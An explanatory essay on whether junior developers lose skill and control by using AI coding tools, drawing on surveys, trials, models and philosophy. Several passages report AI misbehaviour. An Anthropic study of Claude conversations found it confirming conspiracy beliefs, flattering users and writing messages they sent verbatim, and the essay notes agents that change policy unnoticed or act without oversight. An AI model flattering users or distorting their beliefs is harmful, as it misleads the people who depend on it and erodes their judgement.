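# Do people trade skill and control for convenience when they use AI? The case of junior developers and AI coding tools

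## What is being traded, and how a junior developer learns

AI coding tools explain, write and change software on instructions in plain language. They save programmers time, but they also take over some of the work through which programmers have learned their trade and kept track of what their software does. The question of whether people give up skill and control for convenience when they use AI applies to many occupations. Software development is a good place to study it because programmers use the tools daily and researchers have tested the tools' effects on skill in experiments. Junior developers, programmers in the first years of paid work, are the clearest case because the tools can do the tasks that would have taught them.

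A junior developer at an online shop is asked to fix a bug after a customer complains that the site subtracted a voucher twice. She can investigate it herself. She reproduces the bug, finds that it appears only when a customer goes back from the payment page to the basket, and reads the basket code until she sees that it subtracts the voucher every time the page loads. That may take an afternoon. She can instead paste the code into a chatbot, ask why the total is wrong, and get an explanation and corrected code within seconds. Or she can describe the bug in one sentence to a coding agent, which will find the file, change it, run the shop's tests and return the fix for her approval.

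### Skill, understanding and the decision

The afternoon would have taught her something about finding faults that she could use on the next fault. Skill formation means acquiring a new ability. Deskilling means losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a tool does the work that would have built or maintained it. A junior mostly risks never acquiring the ability, which is hard to notice because there is no earlier performance to compare with.

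Her comprehension of this code is a separate matter. Comprehension means knowing what the code contains, what it does and what would happen if someone changed it. She will need it if the basket fails again or a colleague wants to add gift cards.

The repair also involves deciding whether a customer who holds two different vouchers should get both discounts. One fix blocks any second discount, and another subtracts each voucher once. Someone at the shop ought to make that choice, because it is a matter of shop policy. If the agent's repair blocks all second discounts and she approves it without noticing, the policy changes without anyone having chosen it. Delegation (handing a task or decision to an AI system instead of doing it oneself) can therefore reduce a person's autonomy (running one's own work and life by one's own judgement and values) even when the code is faultless.

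A developer can suffer one of these losses without the others. A programmer with twenty years' experience who gives the fault to an agent loses some understanding of one change but hardly any skill. A junior who reads the chatbot's explanation carefully may understand the repair completely and be no better at finding the next fault, because she didn't find this one herself. If she types in exactly what her team leader dictates, she may come to understand the code, but she makes no decisions about it. Skill is also the hardest to recover because it takes months of practice, whereas she can read the code tomorrow and can usually reverse a bad decision.

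### How programmers learn at work

University courses teach programming languages and principles, mostly on small programs. A working product can have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, some written by people who have since left. Newcomers have to learn that code and how to navigate similar code, largely by working on it.

Teams start junior developers on small tasks, such as a wrong label, a missing check on a form or a duplicated voucher, because mistakes there do little harm. These tasks require far more reading than writing. A developer may have to trace the voucher through ten files to change three lines, and after twenty such repairs she knows roughly how the product fits together.

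Most of this does not work at the first attempt. The program stops with an error message, she changes something, and it stops somewhere else. Debugging means finding the cause of a fault by making guesses and testing each one. For example, if the page load is to blame, the total should be wrong after one reload and worse after two. A failed guess is useful because it shows her where she misunderstood the program. Experienced programmers debug faster, largely because they have seen many faults before and try the likely cause first.

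In code review, a senior colleague reads her change before it enters the shared code. The senior may point out that the gift-card page has the same fault, or ask why she stored the discounted price instead of recalculating it each time. She has to understand her code to answer. Acharya (2025) writes in *Generative AI and the Transformation of Software Development Practices*, an overview of the field, that engineers who write code or adapt it from known sources usually learn its logic along the way and come to feel that it is theirs.

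The firm pays for a working basket page, and the junior developer learns as a by-product of building it. This learning is easy to lose, because a tool can produce the page without the work that teaches the developer. The firm's accounts would not show the loss.

The older way of working also had its shortcuts, since programmers have long searched the web for someone else's answer and pasted it in. Vukovic, Krishna and colleagues (2026), in *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise*, surveyed 57 people at a technology company, and over 65% had relied on Google searches before they turned to AI assistants. For them, the assistant partly replaced an older shortcut. But an answer from a forum rarely fitted the program exactly, so the programmer had to adapt it. AI-written code often fits with minimal changes, as Acharya points out, and that makes it easy to accept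 without analysis.

### What chatbots and agents do

Both kinds of tool use a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text and code to produce text that fits what came before. They differ in what the surrounding software lets the model act on.

A coding chatbot answers questions and writes code in a chat. The programmer describes the problem, receives an explanation or a draft, asks for changes until she is satisfied, then puts the code in place and runs it. In the case of the doubled voucher, the chatbot can do most of the diagnosis and write all of the code. She still has to work out which code to show it, judge whether the explanation fits what she saw on the screen, and test the result. How much she learns must depend a good deal on her request, since "explain why this happens" and "give me the corrected file" are equally easy to type. Vukovic and colleagues, summarizing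 earlier research, report that the tools support novices and help them understand large bodies of code, but also bring a risk of shallow learning and over-reliance.

A coding agent edits and runs code in the programmer's project itself. Its model can use tools, which are commands that search files, change them and run programs, and it works in a loop. The agent searches for the voucher code, makes a change, runs the tests, feeds any error message back into the model and tries again until the tests pass. Acharya sketches a bug-fixing agent that doesn't even need an opening instruction. It monitors the code, attempts a repair whenever a test fails, has a second agent run the tests again, and may use a third to search the documentation. *Survey Questions*, from DORA, a Google research programme on software teams, similarly distinguishes "chat" from "agent mode", which it describes as AI working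 in the background, "possibly making changes without direct oversight".

When the junior uses an agent, the error messages go to the agent, and she does not see its failed guesses. She states the goal and can approve the result without reading it. The senior still reviews the change, but when he asks why the discounted price is stored, she may have no answer. Some programmers guard against this with a rule. Acharya quotes the developer Simon Willison, who will not add production code that he could not explain. The opposite habit is "vibe coding", the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's name for taking the AI's code with little or no scrutiny. A developer can use an agent either way. Research has lagged behind agents, however. Vukovic and colleagues reviewed 35 user surveys from 2023 to 2025 and found a notable lack of work on them.

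### How many developers use them

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), from the company behind a question-and-answer site for programmers, drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 66% of those who answered the question on tools use coding assistants or agents, and 63% use chatbots. Of those who use assistants or agents, 73% do so daily. Debugging is among the most common purposes, at 61%, so the junior with her voucher is a typical user.

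The 66% figure combines agents with simpler assistants. For agents alone, Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports daily use at work of 37% in a smaller survey from April 2026, up from 14% in 2025. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) shows use of AI tools in general rising from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. The company then reworded the question, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains, so the 2026 figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The respondents are also volunteers, many of whom come through Stack Overflow's own site and mailing list.

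JetBrains, which makes programming software and sells AI coding tools, reports higher numbers in *AI Coding Agents* (2026). Of the more than 15,000 professional developers it surveyed between May and July 2026, 90% used coding agents at work at least weekly and 68% daily. Part of the gap with Stack Overflow probably comes from who answered and what each company asked. JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026) puts the average share of code written entirely by agents at about 47%, a rough figure because respondents estimated it themselves in broad bands.

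A European survey had similar results. *AI use rises as developers still value coding skills* (Salivio, 2026) reports on a December 2026 study by DevITJobs, a job site. The site gathered 15,729 responses through its own job boards, so it may have reached more job-seekers than a neutral sample would. About 94% of respondents said their workplace uses AI tools, and 45% write half or less of their code themselves. Of all respondents, 49% thought AI makes it harder for juniors to compete for jobs.

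Experienced developers are more likely than juniors to delegate most of their code to AI agents. ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？* (2026), a Japanese report on the JetBrains data, says that agents write over 80% of the code for 25% of developers with six or more years' experience, and for 18% of those with one or two. Juniors more often write code themselves with AI help. But they are more likely to think the AI's solutions are better than their own. In IT之家's *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), a Chinese report on JetBrains' wider annual study, 60% of developers with one or two years' experience think so, compared with 47% of those with sixteen years or more. The juniors may well be right, which gives them good reason to accept the AI's answer, but they also have a great deal to learn from working out their own.

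Few developers say they trust AI output blindly. In the Stack Overflow survey, 48% trust it when they can easily verify it, and only 6.6% trust it for important work decisions. In the DevITJobs survey, 59% say they always check it. But checking code takes skill, which a developer who never learned to debug is likely to lack.

### Preferences, trials and effect sizes

In the DevITJobs survey, 82% of respondents call learning to code worthwhile. That is a stated preference, or what people say they want, whereas a revealed preference is what their choices show. The 45% who write half or less of their own code are closer to showing a revealed preference, although a strict measure would observe the choice instead of asking about it. The two figures need not conflict, since a person can value an ability and not use it on a busy day. A choice also reveals a preference only to the extent that the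 person had alternatives and knew the downsides of each. In the same survey, 67% had noticed more pressure to be productive because of AI tools. Stated preferences can also change quickly. In JetBrains' research, 54% of developers would not yet leave debugging to AI, down from 76% a year before, according to ITmedia's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変* (2026).

Surveys cannot show how a tool affects skill. If heavy users of agents turned out to be better programmers than light users, the reason might be that senior developers delegate more. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning people to conditions by chance, which makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition. Libnanews' *Developers* (2026) describes trials of this kind at Microsoft, Accenture and a third American company, which randomly chose which of 4,867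 developers got access to GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Those trials counted completed tasks, but measuring skill requires testing the developers themselves.

Suppose that researchers divide 50 junior developers by chance into two groups of 25, let one group use a chatbot for a task, and then give everyone the same comprehension test without it. (The numbers are invented.) The group that worked unaided averages 70 points and the chatbot group 62. Whether 8 points is a lot depends on how much individuals differ. Cohen's d divides the gap between the averages by the spread of individual scores, which statisticians measure as the standard deviation. If the spread is 10 points,

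d = (70 − 62) / 10 = 0.8,

which by convention counts as large. With a spread of 20 points the same gap would give only 0.4. A large d still leaves much overlap. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.8 means that about 79% of the unaided group beat the chatbot group's average, yet a randomly drawn chatbot user would outscore a randomly drawn unaided developer about 29 times in 100. Groups of 25 also give a loose estimate: the true d could plausibly lie anywhere between about 0.2 and 1.4.

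### Three views of the same choice

Suppose the junior gives the voucher fault to the agent. One view is that she is doing what people generally do when offered comfort, and that she and others like her will keep giving up skill and control even as the losses grow. A second view is that handing work over is ordinary and often wise, because it frees her for things that matter more to her than how a basket page works. A third is that she would rather have learned to fix the fault herself, but employers, deadlines and competitors who use agents leave her little real choice.

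Some working programmers fit the last two. Entrepreneur's *Here’s What a Survey of 30,903 Professionals Reveals About Work and Burnout* (2026) quotes Marc Backes, a senior engineer who finds his work less fulfilling since he began passing it to agents. He says his manager does not push him to use them, but he expects to be left behind if he does not keep up. Simon Willison, who is his own manager, finds his job much more fulfilling with the tools because he can finish projects alone that once needed a small team. These two examples do not show which experience is more common.

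Evidence can address much of the disagreement, including whether developers who use these tools learn less, by how much, and whether they notice and choose the tool anyway. If they don't notice the loss, it is hard to say that they accepted it in exchange for convenience. If their employer has in effect already made the choice, their use of the tool tells us little about what they want. It also matters how long the skill will be useful. Losing the ability to find faults by hand matters little if agents soon find them all, but it is serious if somebody must still catch the agents' mistakes. The choice may also be less stark than the voucher case suggests, if juniors can use an agent in ways that leave them able to do the next repair without it.

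## The view that people will give up control for comfort

If the first view is right, the junior developer will keep giving bugs to the agent to fix even after the habit has begun to harm her. The harm builds up over many choices, each of which can be sensible on the day she makes it, so she need not be lazy or careless.

### The argument, step by step

When a junior developer gives an AI agent a voucher bug to fix, she benefits immediately because her afternoon is free. The loss comes later and in amounts too small to notice, because each repair would have taught her only a little. After two hundred repairs the loss is large, but she chose to delegate them one at a time.

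The company that sells a coding agent has little reason to stop a junior developer from relying on it. The company learns within seconds whether she liked an answer but may never find out whether she could still work alone a year later. An agent that made her try for twenty minutes before it helped might teach her more, but she would probably switch to one that helped right away.

Meanwhile, with less practice, she becomes slower and makes more mistakes when she works alone, so the agent's advantage over her grows even if the agent never improves. She may end up more dependent on it than she would have agreed to be at the start.

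*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested the beginning of this sequence in randomised trials with 1,222 people, using fractions and reading comprehension instead of code. In the first experiment, one group worked on twelve fraction problems with an AI assistant in a sidebar, which would give the solution to anyone who typed "answer?". The other group had no help. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. The AI group had done better with the assistant, but without it they solved 57% of the problems, against 74% for the other group, and skipped 20%, against 11%.

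Part of that gap may have come from the design, which excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems. Weak participants with an AI could pass that filter easily. A second experiment used a pretest instead, and the gap shrank, with AI users scoring 71% and the unaided group 77% (Cohen's d = 0.20). The difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers did worst, at 65%, while those who had asked for hints scored 76%, about the same as the unaided group. However, people chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them could explain that result.

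These trials show a gain and a drawback within about fifteen minutes, but they cannot show what happens over years. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026) cautions that existing experiments do not establish whether short-term effects become lasting losses of skill.

### How a population could get stuck

So far, most work on the later steps is theoretical. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) built a mathematical model to test whether these steps are consistent with one another. Each worker does a task either alone or with AI. She gets a benefit equal to her skill, s, which lies between 0 and 1, when she works alone, and a fixed benefit, b, regardless of her skill, when she uses AI. Her skill rises towards 1 while she works alone and decays towards 0 while she uses AI. From time to time she looks at a randomly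 chosen colleague, and she is more likely to copy one who is doing better.

Suppose everyone starts as an expert, with s = 1. AI spreads only if b is greater than 1, so the experts switch only when AI is better than they are. Going back is harder, because someone who gives up AI earns what her own decayed skill is worth, which at first is close to nothing, while her colleagues still earn b. In Lambiotte's standard case, workers reconsider about five times in the period that skill takes to adjust, and the population returns to independent work only if b drops below about 0.32. At b = 0.6, a worker who quits AI does worse than her colleagues until her own skill reaches 0.6. Lambiotte's formula implies that only about 6% would keep working without AI for that long.

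When b is between 0.32 and 1, the population can settle in either state, depending on its history. A period of cheap, excellent AI could raise b above 1 for long enough that everyone switches to AI. If prices then rise and b falls to 0.6, people stay with AI and earn 0.6 each, although a population of experts would earn 1. Nobody chose that result, but anyone who gives up AI on their own is worse off for a while. If people relearn twice as fast, the point of return rises from 0.32 to 0.49. The speed of forgetting does not change it.

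The model depends on assuming that workers copy what they see without looking ahead, and that AI is worth as much to a novice as to an expert. The second assumption is doubtful in programming, where a developer who can read the agent's code will catch more of its mistakes. The first may matter less, because *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) describes another model in which a more capable AI can leave people less productive in the long run even when they look ahead. Both models show that a population could get stuck, but we can't use either to predict whether one will.

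### Tocqueville's guardian and "Gradual Disempowerment"

In 1840, Tocqueville worried in *Democracy in America* that people in democratic nations would give up control for comfort. He expected their rulers to be more like guardians than tyrants. He imagined a mild government that would look after people's security, pleasures and main concerns, until all that remained was to "spare them all the care of thinking and all the trouble of living". People would lose their freedom by not using it. He thought obedience in small matters was especially dangerous because it happens every day and slowly weakens the habit of deciding. People who had given up running their own affairs would then be poor judges of who should govern them.

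Tocqueville also thought that people want both to be led and to stay free, and try to satisfy both wishes by electing their guardian. A developer who approves an agent's changes without reading them is in a similar position. She still makes the final decision, but she gets less and less of the practice she needs to make it well. The comparison has limits, since she can close the program or change supplier, which a citizen cannot do with a government. Tocqueville also did not think people were certain to give up control. In the next chapter he recommended local elected bodies, voluntary associations, a free press and strong courts. He also defended formal procedures, which impatient people dislike, because they slow the powerful down. Code review similarly slows down changes to a software team's code.

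In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to whole societies. A person is disempowered when they lose the ability to form beliefs, make judgements or act on them, and a society when its people lose influence over what happens. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human work and thought. A government that depends on its workers' taxes has reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. States that depend on oil revenue have less reason to do so, and a state that depended on taxes from AI companies might resemble them.

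On this account, people could lose their influence even if no AI system tries to seize power. They also could not count on one institution to correct another. Companies that profit from AI can spend the money on shaping laws and public opinion. If the state supports people who have lost their wages, they depend on the state while it depends less on them. In the milder outcome, people grow richer but have less say. In the worst outcome, they can no longer secure basic necessities, and Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

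Comfort is only part of the paper's argument, and it matters most in the discussion of culture, where people can get patience, affection and personal advice from AI that many cannot easily get from others. In the economy, the main force is competition between firms, which is closer to the view that people have little choice. One of the economic mechanisms applies directly to junior developers. When firms and workers expect AI to take over a task, they stop investing in the human skill before AI can fully replace it, which makes the replacement more likely. For example, a company that expects AI agents to fix every bug by next year has little reason to let a junior developer spend time fixing them.

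Kulveit and colleagues support this view with reasoning and historical parallels, but they do not measure how much control people have already given up. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of scenarios in which this happens gradually, points out that they all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption.

### What 1.5 million conversations show

The best direct evidence on whether people hand over their judgement comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain carried out the study at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Their two co-authors also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

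The researchers looked for three kinds of distortion. Their example is a person deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. In reality distortion, the chatbot leads her to believe something false, such as that the forest is only scrubland. In value judgement distortion, she has the facts right but adopts the chatbot's view of what matters. In action distortion, she knows what she thinks but lets the chatbot write her public comment, which doesn't express her view. Transcripts seldom show what a person truly values, so the researchers scored the potential for distortion, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could cause it.

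A small AI model first removed conversations with little bearing on the question, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe for every kind of distortion. Anthropic gives the example of a user who fears a rare disease because of some common symptoms. The rating is "none" if Claude says that many conditions share those symptoms and suggests seeing a doctor, and "severe" if it confirms the self-diagnosis without caveats. Opus also rated four circumstances that might raise the risk, such as emotional attachment to the chatbot.

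To check Opus's ratings, a person scored 50 conversations on all seven scales. The two ratings matched 74% of the time and were within one level of each other 96% of the time. Fifty conversations is a small sample for checking a category that appears in fewer than one in a thousand, and a difference of one level can still mean confusing "moderate" with "severe". Sharma and colleagues warn against reading the rates as precise.

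Severe potential was rare by Anthropic's figures, appearing in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Mild potential was far more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 for each kind. Rates varied widely by topic. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those on society and culture and on health. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

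In the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that they were victims of a conspiracy, called their partners "toxic", or wrote romantic messages that the users appeared to send word for word. Most of these users had asked for this kind of help, and few objected to what they got.

The trend over time comes from a different sample, because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations only for a limited period. The researchers used more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate or severe potential became more common, with a sharp rise around June 2025. It also rose within the personal topics, so a change in topics cannot fully explain the increase. Users may have become more willing to confide in a chatbot, or different people may have begun leaving ratings. Better models may also have drawn fewer complaints about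 mistakes, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the sample. The researchers could not separate these possible causes.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and this held for all three kinds. Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted on a distorted value judgement or sent words that were not really theirs. Some of these users wrote "it wasn't me" or said they should have trusted their own intuition. Users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still gave a thumbs up more often than average.

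The fall in approval is weaker evidence than it looks, because the scoring model identified these cases partly by expressions of regret and so was bound to pick out unhappy users. The researchers had also found no confirmed case involving value judgements on which to test the model.

The study mostly measures the potential for harm rather than proven harm. Signs that a user had acted on a distorted belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, and signs of a distorted action in 0.018%. Both are probably undercounts, because people who regret following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it. The ratings come only from users who chose to press a button, presumably in a small share of conversations, and people are more likely to do so when an answer is unusually good or bad. The study also comes from a company that examined its own product, used its own model as the judge, and relied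 on private data that outsiders cannot check. However, the company published its scoring instructions, so other companies could repeat the analysis on their own chatbots.

### Which steps have evidence

The immediate gain is well supported, and the trials by Liu and colleagues are good evidence of a small harm soon afterwards. Suppliers plausibly profit from satisfaction in the moment, and the thumbs-up ratings are consistent with this. But Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and that developers use to train chatbots. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the chatbot to take over the user's judgement, generated several answers to each, and used the preference model to select one. This neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers by much, so the training signal encouraged dependence less than the raw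 ratings would suggest. Anthropic reports that flattery, the most common source of reality distortion, has declined from one generation of its models to the next, which suggests that a supplier can work against the incentive.

There is much less evidence that people become unable to stop using AI because they have lost skills. A developer who refuses to work without AI may have lost the skill, or may not want to work slowly. The share of developers unwilling to leave debugging to AI has fallen recently, but this could equally be because developers are gradually becoming more reliant on AI or because the tools got better at debugging.

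People can also lose a skill without losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but still gets where she wants to go with GPS. The junior's case is more serious if she needs the lost skill to judge what the agent has done. If she cannot tell that its repair has changed the shop's voucher policy, she has lost some control too.

The study would probably miss that case because its first filter discarded purely technical conversations and its scoring rules count faulty code as a failed task rather than as reality distortion. The low rate for software is therefore weak evidence about whether programmers are losing skill or control at work.

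It is even harder to generalise from these conversations to whole populations. Someone who has five conversations a day has about 1,800 a year. If severe reality distortion were spread evenly, at 1 in 1,300, every such user would encounter it at least once a year. If it is concentrated in a few people, most users will never encounter it, while some will encounter it constantly. The researchers examined conversations one at a time, so they cannot tell which is true. Anthropic says the patterns mostly involve users who repeatedly seek guidance on emotional decisions, which suggests that the problem is concentrated in a few people rather than a whole population drifting into dependence.

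Tocqueville's worry, like the junior developer's, is about small surrenders that nearly everyone makes every day. The mild cases resemble these more than the severe ones do, but the scoring rules count a user who asks "should I send this now?" as mild, and asking that once does almost no harm. To find out whether the effects add up, researchers would have to follow the same people for years and periodically test what they can still do and decide alone.

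## The view that handing work to AI is an ordinary and often good choice

A junior developer who gives the voucher bug to an agent misses an afternoon's practice at debugging. People who hold the second view accept this, but they argue that if she spent the afternoon making the shop's pages usable for blind customers, which she cares about more, she ran her working day by her own judgement. Nobody has time to learn everything, and on this view deciding not to learn a skill is as much an exercise of autonomy as deciding to learn it. A colleague who made her fix every bug by hand would be imposing his own idea of a good programmer.

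People who hold this view need to assume only that people can usually tell a good trade from a bad one, not that delegation is always wise. Those who hold the first view doubt that people can do this.

### Skills that earlier tools replaced

Early programmers wrote instructions in the form that the processor executes, or in a notation close to it. Compilers took over that work by translating more readable languages into those instructions. Most programmers today could not do it by hand, and few miss it. Calculators have similarly taken over much long division, and satellite navigation much map reading. *Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI*, a paper on advanced students, points out that writing, diagrams, notebooks and calculators have long been part of how people remember, compare and decide. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought this a clear gain, writing in a passage quoted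 in *High-dimensional Metaverse Platforms and the Virtually Extended Self* that off-loading mental tasks "releases us from the limitations of our animal brains".

The comparison between coding agents and tools such as compilers and calculators is weaker than it first looks, because those tools save the programmer labour without making decisions for her. A compiler carries out what she wrote. If her code subtracts a voucher on every page load, so does the compiled program, and she can find the mistake in her own code. A calculator gives the one right answer to the sum she typed. A coding agent starts from a sentence and has to decide what the sentence leaves out, including what happens to a customer with two different vouchers. Satellite navigation is a closer match because it chooses the route, but a driver soon finds out whether she has arrived, while a wrong voucher rule could stay in place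 for months.

Most people who use a calculator also learned some arithmetic at school, so they can see that 4,000 divided by 20 is not 2,000. A junior developer who delegates debugging to AI from her first week has no such background. The history of tools shows that people can safely drop some skills, particularly when the tool does exactly what they ask, but it doesn't show that debugging is one of those skills.

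### Tools as part of the mind

Some philosophers would question whether a person who thinks with a tool has lost anything. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed that a mind can extend beyond the brain into objects. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* describes their best-known example. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has dementia, gets there by looking up the address in his notebook. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers count it as part of his mind.

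Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), arguing that "it is our basic nature to build hybrid thinking systems". In an interview quoted by Downes, a writer on education, Clark said he expects people to get used to extending their minds with more personalised AI.

If the agent is part of the junior's mind, taking it away before a test is like taking away Otto's notebook before asking him for the address. Liu and colleagues did something similar when they removed people's AI assistant and gave them more fraction problems. On Clark's account, the lower scores show that people depended on the assistant, but not that they had become worse thinkers. This is a fair objection to treating every drop in unaided performance as harm. Still, a junior who might lose access to the agent has good reason to find out how well she can work without it.

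According to *Enacting Media*, the theory also counts an object as part of the mind only if it is, among other things, reliable, trustworthy and accessible. Otto believes the address when he reads it, but the Stack Overflow survey showed that few developers treat AI output that way. Otto presumably also wrote the address down himself, whereas the agent's repair may contain a voucher rule that the junior has never considered. If she has to check the agent's work, the agent is more like a colleague than part of her memory.

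Clark does not think offloading is good in itself. He tells New Scientist that "offloading begets offloading" can happen, which is close to the spiral feared by people who hold the first view. He also worries that people who think with online services are vulnerable if those services become unavailable.

### A rule for when to delegate

Whether or not the agent is part of her mind, the junior can ask if delegating a kind of task is worth it. She should delegate when the time she saves over all uses is greater than the chance of needing the skill unaided, multiplied by what it would cost her not to have it:

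n × t > p × C

Here n is the number of times the task will come up in the period she has in mind, and t is the number of hours the tool saves each time. p is the chance that she will have to do the task without the tool, and C is the number of hours she would then lose by lacking the skill. The numbers in the two examples below are invented.

The shop's forms have to reject badly written postcodes and phone numbers. Programmers usually check these with regular expressions, a compact notation for patterns in text that is hard to read and easy to forget. Suppose the junior needs 40 of them a year and the tool saves her half an hour on each, or 60 hours over three years. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance she will have to write one alone, and that learning enough to do so would take her 16 hours. The expected time spent learning is 0.1 × 16 = 1.6 hours, so she should delegate. She should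 do so even if she were certain to need the skill one day, because 16 hours is far less than 60.

The same calculation gives a different answer for debugging. Suppose she would give the agent 100 bugs over the same three years and save two hours on each, or 200 hours in total. She estimates a 50% chance that at some point the agent will fail to find a bug or be unavailable on a day when customers can't pay. Being unable to debug would then take up 600 hours, mostly for the practice she would have to catch up on, plus her colleagues' time. The expected loss is 0.5 × 600 = 300 hours, which is more than the 200 she would save, so she should learn to debug.

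The answer depends heavily on p. Delegating and learning are equally good when p is 200/600, or one in three. If she thought the chance was only 20%, the expected loss would be 120 hours and she should delegate. Two developers with the same values could reach opposite conclusions because they estimate p differently, and neither knows it well.

The debugging example also shows where the first two views disagree. The expected loss of 300 hours over 100 bugs averages three hours per bug, which is more than the two hours saved. A developer who adds this up beforehand will see that it is a bad trade. Someone who holds the first view can accept this arithmetic and still doubt that people will do it.

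The rule doesn't account for enjoyment, or for the fact that the gain and the loss may go to different people. A developer who enjoys debugging loses that pleasure as well as the skill. If the firm gets the 200 hours and the junior discovers the gap in her skills at her next job, delegation can be good for the firm but bad for her.

### How much the tools raise output

Studies of output help estimate the time saved, which is the left side of the rule. The trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company are especially useful because the developers who got GitHub Copilot first were chosen at random. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) counted pull requests, packages of changes that a developer submits for review. Across the three companies, developers who took up Copilot completed 26.08% more per week. The standard error is 10.3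 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%. The separate estimates were 27% at Microsoft, 18% at Accenture and 54% at the third company, and only Microsoft's was statistically significant. *Management Science* has since accepted the paper, with the same overall figure and a note that results varied between the experiments.

At Microsoft, junior developers' output rose by 21% to 40%, depending on the measure, compared with 7% to 16% for seniors. This gives the second view some support, but most of the differences between the two groups were not statistically significant. The trials tested the Copilot of 2022 and 2023, which suggested code as the developer typed. A junior using it would still have had to find the voucher bug herself. Cui and colleagues note that they estimate a much smaller gain than a 2023 laboratory experiment by Peng and colleagues,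 in which Copilot cut the time for one programming task by more than half. They suggest this is because some real work suits the tool less well and coding is only part of a developer's job.

Studies of newer tools find larger effects but have weaker designs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on AI tool use. By April 2026, average monthly pull requests per active developer had risen from 21.2 to 44.3, or 2.09 times the earlier level.

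AI probably did not cause all of that increase. When He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and adjusted for monthly changes that affected everyone, their main estimate was 1.46 times. The developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the researchers can't determine the exact effect. Two stricter methods estimated average gains from adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant, although the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case. The gain did not differ significantly between engineering grades, so this study did not reproduce the advantage for juniors seen at Microsoft.

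The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that someone later had to undo did not rise. But the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Some of the time that developers saved therefore became work for reviewers, and less human review also means less teaching for junior developers.

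There is little sign that the developers gained free time. They were active on 15.2 days a month instead of 14.1, and the share of activity outside normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. However, the company was trying to double its output, so it is not the best place to test whether AI gives developers more free time.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, asked how much of the extra code becomes finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They paired each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption were much larger for code than for releases, which are versions of a program packaged for use:

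| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Agents working alongside the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

When Demirer and colleagues combined these tools with agents that work on their own, commits rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Their explanation is that people still have to do much of the later work, such as reviewing and testing, and that extra code is a poor substitute for it. They express this in a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, if the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the next stage is multiplied by

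(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

In the model, twice as much code (A = 2) raises output by about 43% at the next stage and about 25% at the stage after that. The next stage can't gain more than about 59%, however much code the tool writes. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylised. Agents also do better at the middle stages than it predicts, probably because they take over some of the later work.

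This study was not a randomised trial, and people may adopt a tool just as they start a busy period. To check for this, the researchers looked at developers who had adopted Docker, a popular programming tool that doesn't use AI. Their commits rose by 23% in the long run, so busy periods could explain part of the 109% rise for agents, but probably not most of it.

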